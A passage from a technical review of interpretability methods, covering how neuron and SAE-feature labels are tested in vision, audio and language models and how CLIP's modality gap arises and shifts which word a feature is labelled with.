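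A unit can also need one label for the inputs that activate it and another for its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the model's answers to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs suggest a neuron with two unrelated subjects, although it adds the same name to both answers. An earlier automatic description of the inputs that activate it does not mention "John".

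### Why examples don't settle a label

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a similar problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing at more rabbits doesn't help, because the parts and the stages are there whenever the rabbit is.

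Now suppose that the five pictures that activate a feature most strongly all show a furry dog on grass. "Dog", "fur" and "lawn" fit them equally well, and five more pictures of the same kind would still fit all three. Other pictures would separate them:

| Test picture | If "dog" is right | If "fur" is right | If "lawn" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairless dog on tiles | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
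| Cat on a sofa | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Empty lawn | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

If the feature were inactive for all three, it might respond only to a combination, such as a furry animal on grass. There is always another candidate label to test, but not every difference between labels matters in practice. The difference between "dog" and "lawn" matters, and the right pictures can show which label fits. No picture can separate "dog" from "undetached dog parts", so choosing one over the other won't make anyone's prediction about a picture wrong.

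In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. A photograph of a cat statue would help separate "cat" from "cat-shaped thing", but a collection of photographs may not include one. They also ask whether the answer depends on the inputs that activate the representation or on the behaviour that follows. If it depends even partly on behaviour, looking at pictures isn't enough to establish what the representation stands for, however many there are.

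Methods that start from a word have the same problem. TCAV, a method Freiesleben discusses, learns a direction for a concept from pictures with and without it. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the pictures, the direction labeled "basketball" may represent "orange" instead.

### Drawing the label

*CoSy* (2024) introduced a way to test any label, including one for which nobody has annotated pictures. An image generator draws a set of pictures from the label. The network under study then processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs of random things, and the researcher compares how strongly each set activates the neuron. *LINE* (2026) describes the two scores that the benchmark uses:

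$$\text{AUC} = P(a_{\text{label}} > a_{\text{control}}), \qquad d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{label}} - \bar{a}_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}}.$$

One score for a label is the chance that a picture generated from it activates the neuron more than a control photograph does, with ties counting as half. A second score is the difference between the average activations for the generated pictures and the control photographs, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. The percentages in the steering study were scores of the first kind.

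The test is good at detecting labels with poor coverage, but it can miss a label that is too narrow. Suppose a feature is equally active for all dogs and inactive for everything else, and someone labels it "golden retriever". ImageNet has 118 dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so dogs make up 11.8% of a control set with the same number of pictures from each class. Every drawing of a golden retriever activates the feature more than the other 88.2% of the pictures do and ties with the dogs, so the label scores 94.1%, the same as "dog" would.

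Image generators add another problem because they also draw an object's surroundings. If most of the images generated for "dog" include grass, a feature that responds to lawns could score well with the label "dog". *LINE* is a labelling method that also generates pictures of candidate concepts. Scoring its labels with *CoSy* may therefore favour words that image generators draw in a typical way, whether or not the feature responds to what those words name in real photographs.

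### Changing one thing in a picture

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used real photographs and changed one thing at a time. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of two collections. CUB has photographs of birds annotated for 312 attributes, such as belly colour, and COCO has everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

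Klotz and colleagues first looked for the features whose activity best matched each annotation, as measured by $F_1$. An SAE can split "striped belly" into a feature for stripes and one for bellies, so they also let up to three features jointly match an annotation. Larger SAEs have more features and so more chances to match by accident. To correct for this, they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

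They then had an image editor make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect. After checks, they kept 2,933 pairs of birds, in which, for example, a plain breast became spotted, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed. Their score for the SAE's response is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in activity of the features matched to the added attribute, counting active as 1 and inactive as 0, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. Suppose the breasts of 100 birds change from plain to spotted. The "spotted" feature switches on for 60 of them and off for 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.55. The "plain" feature switches off for 40 and on for 10, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30. The score is therefore 0.85 out of a maximum of 2.

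SAEs that matched the annotations well did not always respond well to the edits. For one type of SAE trained on CLIP's bird embeddings, the match kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs, the two scores rose together for the birds. For the everyday scenes, the correlation was close to zero when the scores used several features together and negative when they used only one. Someone who chose an SAE for everyday scenes by its match with the annotations could therefore get one that responds to the edits worse than most.

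One feature was matched to "sports ball", but the four pictures that activated it most were all about tennis. Two clearly showed a ball and a third was annotated as containing one, but the fourth had neither a clearly visible ball nor the annotation, so "tennis" would be a better name. Faulty annotations can also lead to a poor label. Another feature was matched to "orange upperparts", but three of the four pictures that activated it most showed birds with orange on their underparts, which suggests that the feature represents orange plumage in general.

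The edits were imperfect. Features matched to attributes that an edit should have left unchanged changed anyway in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues call these rates low, although 21% is a lot for someone relying on one feature. When they rechecked a sample of the bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter, they rejected about one in ten.

This test also doesn't check Freiesleben's second condition, which concerns the feature's role in the model. It measures how the feature responds when the picture is edited, but a feature could respond perfectly to every edit and still have no effect on the output. Testing its role requires changing the feature itself and recording what the model does. Klotz and colleagues suggest manipulating the matched features as future work.

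### Testing labels on new recordings

In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) tested labels on recordings they had not used to choose the labels. They trained two small classifiers, one for five genres of music and one for five instruments. Each took 57 measurements of a three-second clip as input and had 32 neurons in its last hidden layer.

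The tags came from measurements of the clips. A clip in the top quarter for average signal energy got the tag "Loud", and one in the bottom quarter got "Soft". Other tags included "Bright", "Dark", "Rich" and "Smooth". For each neuron, a program searched for a combination of tags, such as "Noisy and Soft", that fitted the clips that activated the neuron strongly and excluded those that activated it weakly.

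A label passed the first test if at least half of the new clips that fitted it drove the neuron to 60% or more of its maximum. Nine genre labels and ten instrument labels passed. Das and Hitzler then used another set of clips to check whether those that fitted the label activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Seven of the genre labels and nine of the instrument labels passed this test too, so 16 of the 64 neurons had a label that passed both tests.

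The first test used only ten clips per neuron, so luck could easily affect the result. A neuron that is strongly active for 30% of all clips would be strongly active for at least five of the ten about 15% of the time, whatever its label. In the first test, a neuron labelled "Crisp and Smooth" was strongly active for 70% of the clips that fitted the label and 10% of the others, but on the second set there was no detectable difference between the two groups ($p = 0.56$). Another neuron, labelled "Dark and Loud", was strongly active for 40% of the clips whether or not they fitted the label.

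The conditions were also favourable, because the classifiers received only the 57 measurements, not the raw sound, and the tags came from those same measurements. Even so, three quarters of the neurons had no label that passed. Das and Hitzler list earlier studies that used a similar approach on image networks, where 19 and 29 of 64 neurons had a label that passed.

### The choice of pictures and vocabulary

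All of these results depend on which inputs the researchers used. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same image model using different collections of annotated pictures and got very different explanations, so an explanation may not hold outside the collection used to produce it. Shone and Dunlap cite a similar finding for language models, where the description of a neuron changed with the dataset.

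A probing set can mislead if it lacks the pictures needed to tell two labels apart, such as pictures of empty lawns for "dog" and "lawn". It can also mislead if it has too few examples of what a label describes, because the matching procedure returns the best features available even when none of them matches well. When Klotz and colleagues looked for the features that best matched "purple underparts", which are rare in the bird collection, none of the four pictures that activated those features most strongly showed purple underparts.

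A label also depends on the list of words it was chosen from, as the otter labelled "beaver" and the experiments by Oikarinen and Weng showed. A label is therefore easier to judge if it comes with that list and the probing set.

### When random words do as well

A description can help a model classify a picture without being true of the picture. Researchers improved CLIP's accuracy by adding details to class names, as in "a hen, which has a red comb". In 2023, Roth, Kim and colleagues replaced the details with random words and characters. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this could sometimes improve accuracy too. One such prompt consisted of a general concept and a class name followed by "which has !32d, #tjli, ^fs0".

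Lin and colleagues compared random and meaningful descriptions on two collections of birds and one of everyday things. Accuracy was similar. They then removed the class names and described each picture only by its scores against the remaining words. If the words capture something visible, pictures with similar scores should look alike. To test this they found each picture's $k$ nearest neighbours by those scores, and its $k$ nearest neighbours in DINOv2's embedding space:

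$$\text{alignment} = \frac{|\text{neighbours by description} \cap \text{neighbours in DINOv2}|}{k}.$$

The random descriptions did much worse than the meaningful ones on this measure. So meaningful descriptions do contain visual information, but accuracy is a poor way to detect it, probably because most of the accuracy comes from the class name.

Xue, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, measured how much CLIP's accuracy depends on the class name. Its average accuracy was 78.24% with class names alone and 24.31% with only descriptions such as "a red beak and striped wings". When CLIP had to choose both the right class and a description that belonged to it, accuracy fell to 2.28%, although part of that drop must come from the larger number of options.

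The similarity scores support the same conclusion. Replacing a correct detail with a wrong one, as in "a bird with blue wheels", lowered the score by 0.23 on average, while replacing the class name lowered it by 5.91. For pictures of flowers, the wrong details scored slightly higher than the right ones. These scores look like cosine similarities multiplied by 100. If so, at CLIP's temperature of 0.01, a prompt with the right detail is only about 1.3 times as probable as one with a wrong detail, while a prompt with the right class name is about 370 times as probable as one with a wrong class name.

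If a labelling method uses CLIP to choose between phrases and the winner is "bird with a striped breast", the score is decent evidence for "bird" but very little evidence for the stripes. CLIP does seem to encode some of this detail, since Xue and colleagues found that it matched descriptions of parts of a picture better when they gave it random crops of that picture.

### Do most neurons have one main job?

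Labelling would be simpler if most neurons had a single meaning. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, argued that they do and that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (either the positive or the negative activity of a neuron) have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. These figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model, and Cammarata notes that they depend on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one thing.

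The essay also reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata puts the share that were easy to interpret at 99 to 100%. This evidence comes from one family of classifiers and may not apply to CLIP and SigLIP, which have different architectures and a different training task.

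Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, found that a neuron in a language model adds two unrelated concepts to the output at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have different meanings on different occasions, so this doesn't show that one label is enough for each neuron.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested prediction directly in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They gave a second model a written description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These are strong results, but random text is an easy comparison for the same reason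 that random photographs are in *CoSy*. The description "dogs" for a neuron that responds only to golden retrievers would usually pass, and passages about other breeds would be a harder test.

Reactions have been mixed. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praised the work but pointed out that interpretability is meant to anticipate what models do in unexpected situations, so the choice of test data matters.

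Model size could also be a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token to predict almost as well as they do with all their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a person would have far more labels to read for each token in a large model.

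Cammarata also revisited the best-known example of a neuron with two meanings, which responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor*, the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. If that is right, "cat" and "car" each had partial coverage and poor specificity, and the neuron had one meaning that neither word expressed. A good test of the label "V shape" would be to show the neuron V-shaped things that are neither cats nor cars.

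## The modality gap and its causes

CLIP scores a picture against phrases whose embeddings lie in a different part of the shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues named this separation the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They found it in CLIP and in models that pair text with videos, medical images or amino-acid sequences. In *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024), Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues needed only two of the embedding's entries to tell every picture from every caption in one version of CLIP.

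### Two measures

Take $N$ pictures and their captions, with embeddings $x_i$ and $y_i$ scaled to length 1. The simplest measure is the distance between the average picture and the average caption:

$$\text{L2M} = \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \right\|.$$

The distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding is 0 when the two averages coincide and can't exceed 2. Liang and colleagues measured 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 captioned pictures from COCO. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) uses the same measure and reports that the gap mostly shrank as either encoder grew. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) reports that a single direction accounts for at least 94% of the squared distance between the averages in CLIP and SigLIP, and uses this to explain why removing the gap helps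 some tasks and harms others.

L2M doesn't depend on which caption belongs to which picture. It would be zero if the captions filled the same region as the pictures, even if each caption lay far from its own picture. It also doesn't account for how spread out the embeddings are. A distance of 0.8 is large if all the pictures lie within 0.3 of one another, but less so if they cover the whole sphere.

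Schrodi and colleagues therefore proposed the *relative modality gap* (RMG). It uses the distance $d = (1 - \text{cosine similarity})/2$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{RMG} = \frac{m}{w + m}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(x_i, y_i), \qquad w = \frac{1}{2N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\big[d(x_i, x_j) + d(y_i, y_j)\big].$$

Here $m$ is the average distance between a picture and its own caption, and $w$ is the average distance between two different items of the same modality. RMG is 0 when every picture coincides with its caption and 0.5 when $m$ equals $w$. Suppose matching pairs have an average cosine similarity of 0.3, and different items of the same modality average 0.5. Then $m$ is 0.35, $w$ is 0.25 and RMG is 0.58. Schrodi and colleagues measured RMGs between 0.53 and 0.60 on COCO for four models trained on unfiltered web data. In those models, a picture is on average further from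 its own caption than two different items of the same modality are from each other.

### Another use of the phrase

Some researchers use "modality gap" to mean that a model performs worse on pictures than on text. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the words in multiple-choice questions with pictures of the things they name. Accuracy fell in all 42 multimodal language models they tested, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points, with an average of 19.6. The drop was much smaller when the pictures showed the written words instead, so most of it came from difficulty recognising the things in the pictures. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports a similar drop when models get a text as an image, and attributes it mainly to the models reasoning less.

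Neither of these results involves the distance between embeddings. They are easy to confuse with the geometric gap because Hua and colleagues define a "relative modality gap" as the loss in accuracy divided by the accuracy on text. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) conflates the two senses and lists geometric separation among the reasons why models do worse on visual tasks. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence, because a language model can learn to use picture vectors that lie far from its word vectors. The explanations below are for the geometric gap.

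### Why the loss tolerates a gap

Training with a contrastive loss can leave the gap open. The loss is lowest when every picture coincides with its caption, but Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* that it is almost as low in many other arrangements, as long as each picture is clearly closer to its own caption than to the others.

A simplified model from Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, shows how little a gap can cost. Give every embedding one extra entry, which is $\gamma$ for pictures and $-\gamma$ for captions, and shrink the rest so that the length stays 1. If $h_i$ and $k_j$ are the original embeddings of picture $i$ and caption $j$, their new similarity is

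$$a_{ij} = (1 - \gamma^2)\, h_i \cdot k_j - \gamma^2.$$

The last term is the same for every pair, so it cancels in the softmax. The factor $1 - \gamma^2$ shrinks all differences between scores, which is equivalent to raising the temperature from $\tau$ to $\tau/(1-\gamma^2)$. If the original averages coincide, the gap is $2\gamma$. A gap of 0.82, as in CLIP, would then have the same effect as raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.012, and training could cancel this by lowering the temperature slightly.

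### Encoders that start in different places

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the state of the encoders before training. A network with random weights maps very different inputs to very similar embeddings. In an untrained ResNet, a common type of image network, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two pictures was 0.99. The embeddings occupy a narrow cone, even when the inputs are random noise. They proved that, under mild conditions, a layer of random weights followed by a ReLU very probably brings two vectors closer in direction, so a deep network narrows the cone layer by layer.

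The direction of the cone depends on the random initial weights. Initialising the same network 25 times and giving it the same data each time produced 25 separate cones. A picture encoder and a text encoder therefore start far apart, whatever the data.

To find out whether this starting gap is necessary, they trained two versions of CLIP on COCO. In the first, which started normally, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the second, they rotated the text embeddings onto the picture embeddings before training, which reduced the starting gap to 0.04, but the gap grew to 0.75 by the end. The starting position affects the final gap, but training also produced a large gap from almost none.

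Chowers and colleagues worked out how training could preserve the initial separation. Training pulls each caption's embedding towards that of its own picture and pushes it away from those of the other pictures. When the two clusters are tight and far apart, the push is stronger than the pull for the captions nearest the pictures, and the reverse is true for those furthest away. Both groups therefore move towards the middle of their cluster, until the captions no longer differ along the line that joins the clusters. The same happens to the pictures. If the push and pull along that line then balance, training aligns the pairs in every other direction and leaves the gap as it is. The balance held approximately in the later stages of their simulations.

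### Mismatched pairs and a falling temperature

Yaras and colleagues studied how fast the gap changes during training. They call a picture and its caption mismatched if either one lies closer to some other caption or picture than to its true partner, even if the caption is accurate. With random weights, nearly every pair is mismatched.

They proved that under these conditions the gap widens at first, because moving the two modalities apart reduces the penalty for all the wrong matches. The gap grew during the first ten steps in each of 100 random initialisations of CLIP.

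Once the pairs match, the gap starts to close, but most contrastive models also learn their temperature. Lowering the temperature reduces the loss by making correct matches more confident, and the temperature falls faster than the gap closes. Yaras and colleagues proved that after training for time $t$, the remaining gap is at least proportional to $1/(\log t)^2$. Training for 100 million steps instead of 10,000 would reduce that minimum only to a quarter of its value. The proof assumes that the gap is at right angles to all other differences and that every pair stays matched by some margin. A CLIP model trained on 2,048 COCO pairs followed the predicted curve even while many of its pairs were still mismatched.

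If the gap persists because the temperature falls, keeping the temperature high should close the gap. CLIP models trained on COCO in the usual way ended with a gap of 0.294. Fixing the temperature at 0.04 reduced the gap to 0.122, and fixing it at 0.1 reduced the gap to 0.019.

### Captions that say less than pictures show

Schrodi and colleagues argue that the modality gap comes mainly from the data. A photograph might show a red car on a wet road at dusk, with a cyclist behind it, while its caption says only "my new car". Schrodi and colleagues call this difference *information imbalance*. The picture encoder has no access to the caption, so it cannot limit its embedding to what the caption mentions, and this limits how close matching pairs can get. Training can then lower the loss further only by moving mismatched pairs apart, which separates the two modalities because every mismatched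 pair consists of a picture and a caption.

Their survey of 98 models gives little direct evidence about causes. Models with a larger gap did slightly better at classifying pictures and finding captions, but model size, embedding size and dataset size were generally more strongly related to performance. Among models trained on the same data, a smaller RMG went with better performance in seven of ten comparisons, most of them too small to be conclusive.

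The experiments are more informative. Schrodi and colleagues made pictures of handwritten digits that varied in five other ways: thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. A full caption named the digit and all five attributes, for example "1-thickening-swelling-fractures-large-blue". Other versions of the dataset paired the same pictures with captions that mentioned only one to four of the attributes. The gap was smaller when the captions mentioned more attributes. With full captions, training closed a gap that had been large at the start, so separate starting cones do not guarantee a gap after training.

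Real captions gave a similar result. The researchers trained CLIP on about 9 million web pictures with all, half or a quarter of each caption, and the gap shrank as they kept more of the caption. In another web dataset, every filter they compared for removing poorly matched pairs also reduced the gap. In the largest models, the RMG fell from 0.586 to 0.531 or 0.543, depending on the filter.

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reaches a compatible result by a different approach. The difference between the average picture embedding and the average text embedding explains most of the gap, but a full account of how the two kinds of embedding differ also has to include information found in only one modality. Text can also contain such information, since captions may express abstractions that correspond to no particular part of the picture (*UOT-Gap*,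 2026).

Chowers and colleagues object that information imbalance doesn't produce a gap in a simple case. They show that for two pictures sharing one caption, the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide. But the argument that imbalance causes a gap needs a second caption, which this example lacks. Without one, nothing can distinguish one pair from the other, so moving the modalities apart doesn't lower the loss.

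Schrodi and colleagues used a slightly richer example, with two pictures and two captions on a circle. Four of the six training pairs were correct, and the other two matched a picture with the wrong caption. In the best arrangement they found, each picture was 84 degrees from its own caption, and the pictures and captions had clearly different averages. So training pairs that conflict can produce a gap even at the lowest possible loss, although the conflict in this example comes from wrong pairings, not missing detail.

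### A loss that separates two views of one digit

Mager and colleagues removed the difference between pictures and text by using only images. They made two altered copies of the same handwritten digit and gave each to its own encoder. The encoders had the same design and starting weights, so identical inputs would have had identical embeddings before training. Any gap would then have to arise during training.

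At a temperature of 0.01, the averages ended 0.75 apart, and a simple classifier could identify with 100% accuracy which encoder had produced an embedding. At 0.09 the distance was 0.07, and at high temperatures the classifier did no better than chance.

Mager and colleagues attribute this to how heavily the loss penalizes mistakes at low temperatures. If a wrong view scores highest, the loss is roughly its score minus the true partner's, divided by the temperature. Suppose the wrong view scores 0.30 and the right one 0.25. By this estimate, the loss at a temperature of 0.01 is about 5. If the encoders bring all the scores closer together until the difference is 0.005, the estimate falls to about 0.5, although the ranking is still wrong. When all the candidates have similar scores, they form a tight cluster some distance from the embedding they are compared with, which is a modality gap.

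Their remedy, xNCE, swaps the picture and text embeddings in some of the pairs in a batch, so that the caption takes the picture's place in the comparisons. Comparing a swapped pair with an unswapped one then means comparing two pictures or two captions. Separating the modalities no longer helps, because if all the pictures were clustered far from the captions, a picture would be closer to other pictures than to its own caption, and the loss would be high.

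At a temperature of 0.01, xNCE reduced the gap between the digit encoders from 0.75 to 0.09. Mager and colleagues also trained CLIP further on COCO, where the gap was 0.88 with the ordinary loss, 0.12 when they swapped 1% of the pairs, and 0.05 when they swapped half. How often the model found the right caption barely changed. Yaras and colleagues arrived at nearly the same remedy from their own explanation of the gap. They exchanged the embeddings of randomly chosen pairs during training.

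### Do the explanations conflict?

Mager and colleagues present their result as evidence that the gap comes from the loss and not from peculiarities of the data. However, the result does not show that information imbalance is irrelevant. Both encoders received the same digit, but the program rotated each view separately by up to 45 degrees, cropped it, changed its brightness and added noise. Each view therefore contained information that the other lacked, such as its rotation and noise, whereas with captions the imbalance is one-sided.

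Schrodi and colleagues ran a closer test with photographs. They too trained two picture encoders that started with the same weights. In one condition both encoders received exactly the same photograph. In the other, the second encoder received a random crop half of the time. All the experiments that began with little or no gap can be compared by the distance between the averages:

| Experiment | Inputs in a pair | Temperature | Final gap |
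|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Photograph and caption | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Mager and colleagues | Two altered views of a digit | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Mager and colleagues | Two altered views of a digit | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | The same photograph twice | Learned | 0.06 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | Photograph and, half of the time, a crop | Learned | 0.27 |

The networks and datasets differ, so only comparisons within a study are safe. In Schrodi and colleagues' study, unshared information made the gap more than four times as large. In Mager and colleagues' study, raising the temperature removed nearly all of the gap while the information in the views stayed the same. Unshared information alone is therefore not enough to produce a large gap, and a low temperature alone may not be either. Mager and colleagues assume in their theory that some pairs can't be matched correctly,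 and Liang and colleagues found in a small simulation that the force keeping the modalities apart disappeared when they removed the mismatched pairs. Repeating the digit experiment at a temperature of 0.01 with two identical views would test directly whether a low temperature is enough.

The digit result shows that the gap can arise without two different modalities and without one side holding more information than the other. It doesn't refute the information-imbalance explanation, and it doesn't quite establish a second sufficient cause. In both studies, the pairs can't be matched perfectly and the loss penalises the resulting mistakes heavily.

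Another experiment by Schrodi and colleagues supports this. They took a CLIP model trained on full captions and continued training it on quarter captions, which make the right match less certain. The model could become less confident by raising the temperature, if it was allowed to change. When they froze the temperature, the gap grew much more, and the probabilities ended up about as uncertain as when the temperature could change. The formula with $1-\gamma^2$ predicts this, since a wider gap and a higher temperature both shrink the differences between the softmax's inputs.

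CLIP fits this explanation less well. Its temperature ended at the lowest value allowed, which suggests that training favoured more confident probabilities. By the same formula, closing the gap would have provided some of that confidence. Yet when Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's picture and text embeddings towards each other, the loss went up. This may be because the formula assumes that the gap is exactly at right angles to everything else, while in real models it is only approximately so. The separate starting points and the slow closing of the gap probably matter more in CLIP than in the small experiments.

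Another explanation is harder to reconcile with the rest. In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) proved that the best possible arrangement of embeddings has no gap, even if each modality has to stay within a cone. They attribute the gap to *dimension collapse*, in which each modality's embeddings use only some of the available dimensions. They also proved that when picture and caption embeddings lie in two different flat subspaces, the arrangement with the lowest loss has a gap whose angle equals the smallest angle between the subspaces. Chowers and colleagues responded with simulations of a few points, in which a gap appeared without collapse and collapse didn't lead to a gap. In their analysis, training removes variation along the gap, so the process that preserves the gap could also cause some of the collapse seen in trained models.

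### What captions teach a picture encoder to keep

For anyone who uses these models to label features, the information-imbalance explanation matters most. Separate starting points and a low temperature affect where the embeddings lie, but incomplete captions also affect what the picture encoder represents. xNCE can bring picture and caption embeddings closer together, but it cannot add details missing from the captions, such as the wet road.

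Contrastive training gives a picture encoder little reason to keep what captions seldom mention. Schrodi and colleagues argue that this explains *object bias*, the tendency of objects to count for more than attributes such as colour or texture. They measure it by

$$\text{MOAD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s_{\text{obj}}^{+} - s_{\text{obj}}^{-}\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s_{\text{att}}^{+} - s_{\text{att}}^{-}\big).$$

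Here $s_{\text{obj}}^{+}$ is the average similarity between two pictures of the same kind of object, and $s_{\text{obj}}^{-}$ is the average between two pictures of different kinds. The other two terms are the same averages for attributes. Suppose the similarity is 0.70 for two shoes, 0.40 for a shoe and a bag, 0.55 for two red things, and 0.50 for a red thing and a blue thing. These invented numbers give a MOAD of 0.125. A positive MOAD means a bias towards objects. Most of the 98 models had a positive MOAD, and it tended to be smaller in models trained on more data.

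Schrodi and colleagues explain this by how often people mention a thing when it is in the picture, rather than by how common the word is overall. In LAION-2B, a collection of 2 billion web pictures, captions contain more words for attributes than for objects. "Red" may be very common overall, but most captions of red cars could still leave it out.

They tested this on the digits by training five models, each with captions that always mentioned one factor, such as colour or thickness, and only sometimes mentioned the others. Each model became biased towards the factor its captions always mentioned. The bias was stronger in the picture encoder than in the text encoder, as one would expect, because the text encoder only has to represent what the caption mentions.

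How often captions mention something explains only part of the bias. In another test, captions always named the digit but mentioned each attribute only some of the time, so that every word was equally common overall. MOAD was between 0.34 and 0.41 in that test, and fell to between 0.14 and 0.22 when captions named the digit and every attribute. The remaining bias may exist because there were ten digits but only two to seven values for each attribute, so knowing the digit usually helped more in picking out the right caption.

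An encoder biased towards objects can still represent other properties. Among the 98 models, those with less object bias weren't clearly better at recognising attributes, and models that were good at recognising objects tended to be good at attributes too. Schrodi and colleagues suggest that encoders represent rarely mentioned properties on a smaller scale or in fewer dimensions. Such a property might still be recoverable from the embedding even if it barely affects the embedding's similarity to any phrase.

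A method that labels features by CLIP scores will therefore favour words for objects over words for their qualities, partly because the people who wrote CLIP's training captions did the same. This bias can affect labels even for a model like DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. If a DINOv2 feature responds to the sheen on wet surfaces, and captions seldom mention sheen, CLIP may rank "road" or "umbrella" above "wet".

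## What the modality gap does to labels

Most of the modality gap behaves like an offset between images and text. If this offset added the same amount to every word's score, it would not affect labels, because the best word would stay the best. But words differ slightly in how far they lie along the offset, and this alone can change a label. The gap would matter a lot if it arose because pictures hold content that no text expresses, since the nearest word would then always leave that content out. Whether pictures hold such content is harder to establish, partly because the usual tool for finding it can make ordinary concepts look as if they had no counterpart in text.

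### How an offset favours some words

The single direction that Sharma and Saxena identified in September 2026 held 94.4 to 99.9% of the squared distance between the averages across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset. Call this direction $v$ and give it length 1. A picture $x$ has the coordinate $\beta_x = x \cdot v$ along it, and $x_\perp$ is the rest of the embedding. Splitting a word $t$ in the same way gives the score

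$$x \cdot t = x_\perp \cdot t_\perp + \beta_x \beta_t.$$

The first term compares the picture and the word in all other directions, and the second is the gap's contribution. As in Yaras and colleagues' simplified model, the second term cancels if every word has the same coordinate $\beta_t$.

A simple way to reduce the gap is to subtract the pictures' average coordinate $\bar\beta$ from every picture. The new score is

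$$(x - \bar\beta v) \cdot t = x \cdot t - \bar\beta \beta_t,$$

so each word's score changes by an amount that depends on its own coordinate. Here is an invented example with an average coordinate of 0.6:

| Word | Original score | Word's coordinate | Change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.24 | −0.50 | +0.30 | 0.54 |
| "fur" | 0.23 | −0.55 | +0.33 | 0.56 |

The subtraction changes the label from "dog" to "fur". If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "dog" at CLIP's temperature of 0.01 falls from 73% to 12%.

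*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* proves when removing modality information reverses a ranking. The gap has to favour one word by more than the remaining directions favour the other. If the picture's own coordinate is also 0.6, the gap favours "dog" by 0.03 and the remaining directions favour "fur" by 0.02, so removing the gap moves "fur" ahead of "dog".

Sharma and Saxena's results don't support a general rule that removing the gap reveals the right label, as it might seem to with "fur". They subtracted the fixed offset for three encoders on five image-classification datasets, and 27% of the predictions changed. About 5.8% of all predictions went from wrong to right and 7.8% from right to wrong, leaving roughly 13.5% that went from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%, so a word's position along the gap seems to hold a little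 useful information. The drop in accuracy is less worrying for anyone labelling features than the fact that more than a quarter of the answers depended on a step that looks like routine preprocessing.

### Four ways to remove the gap

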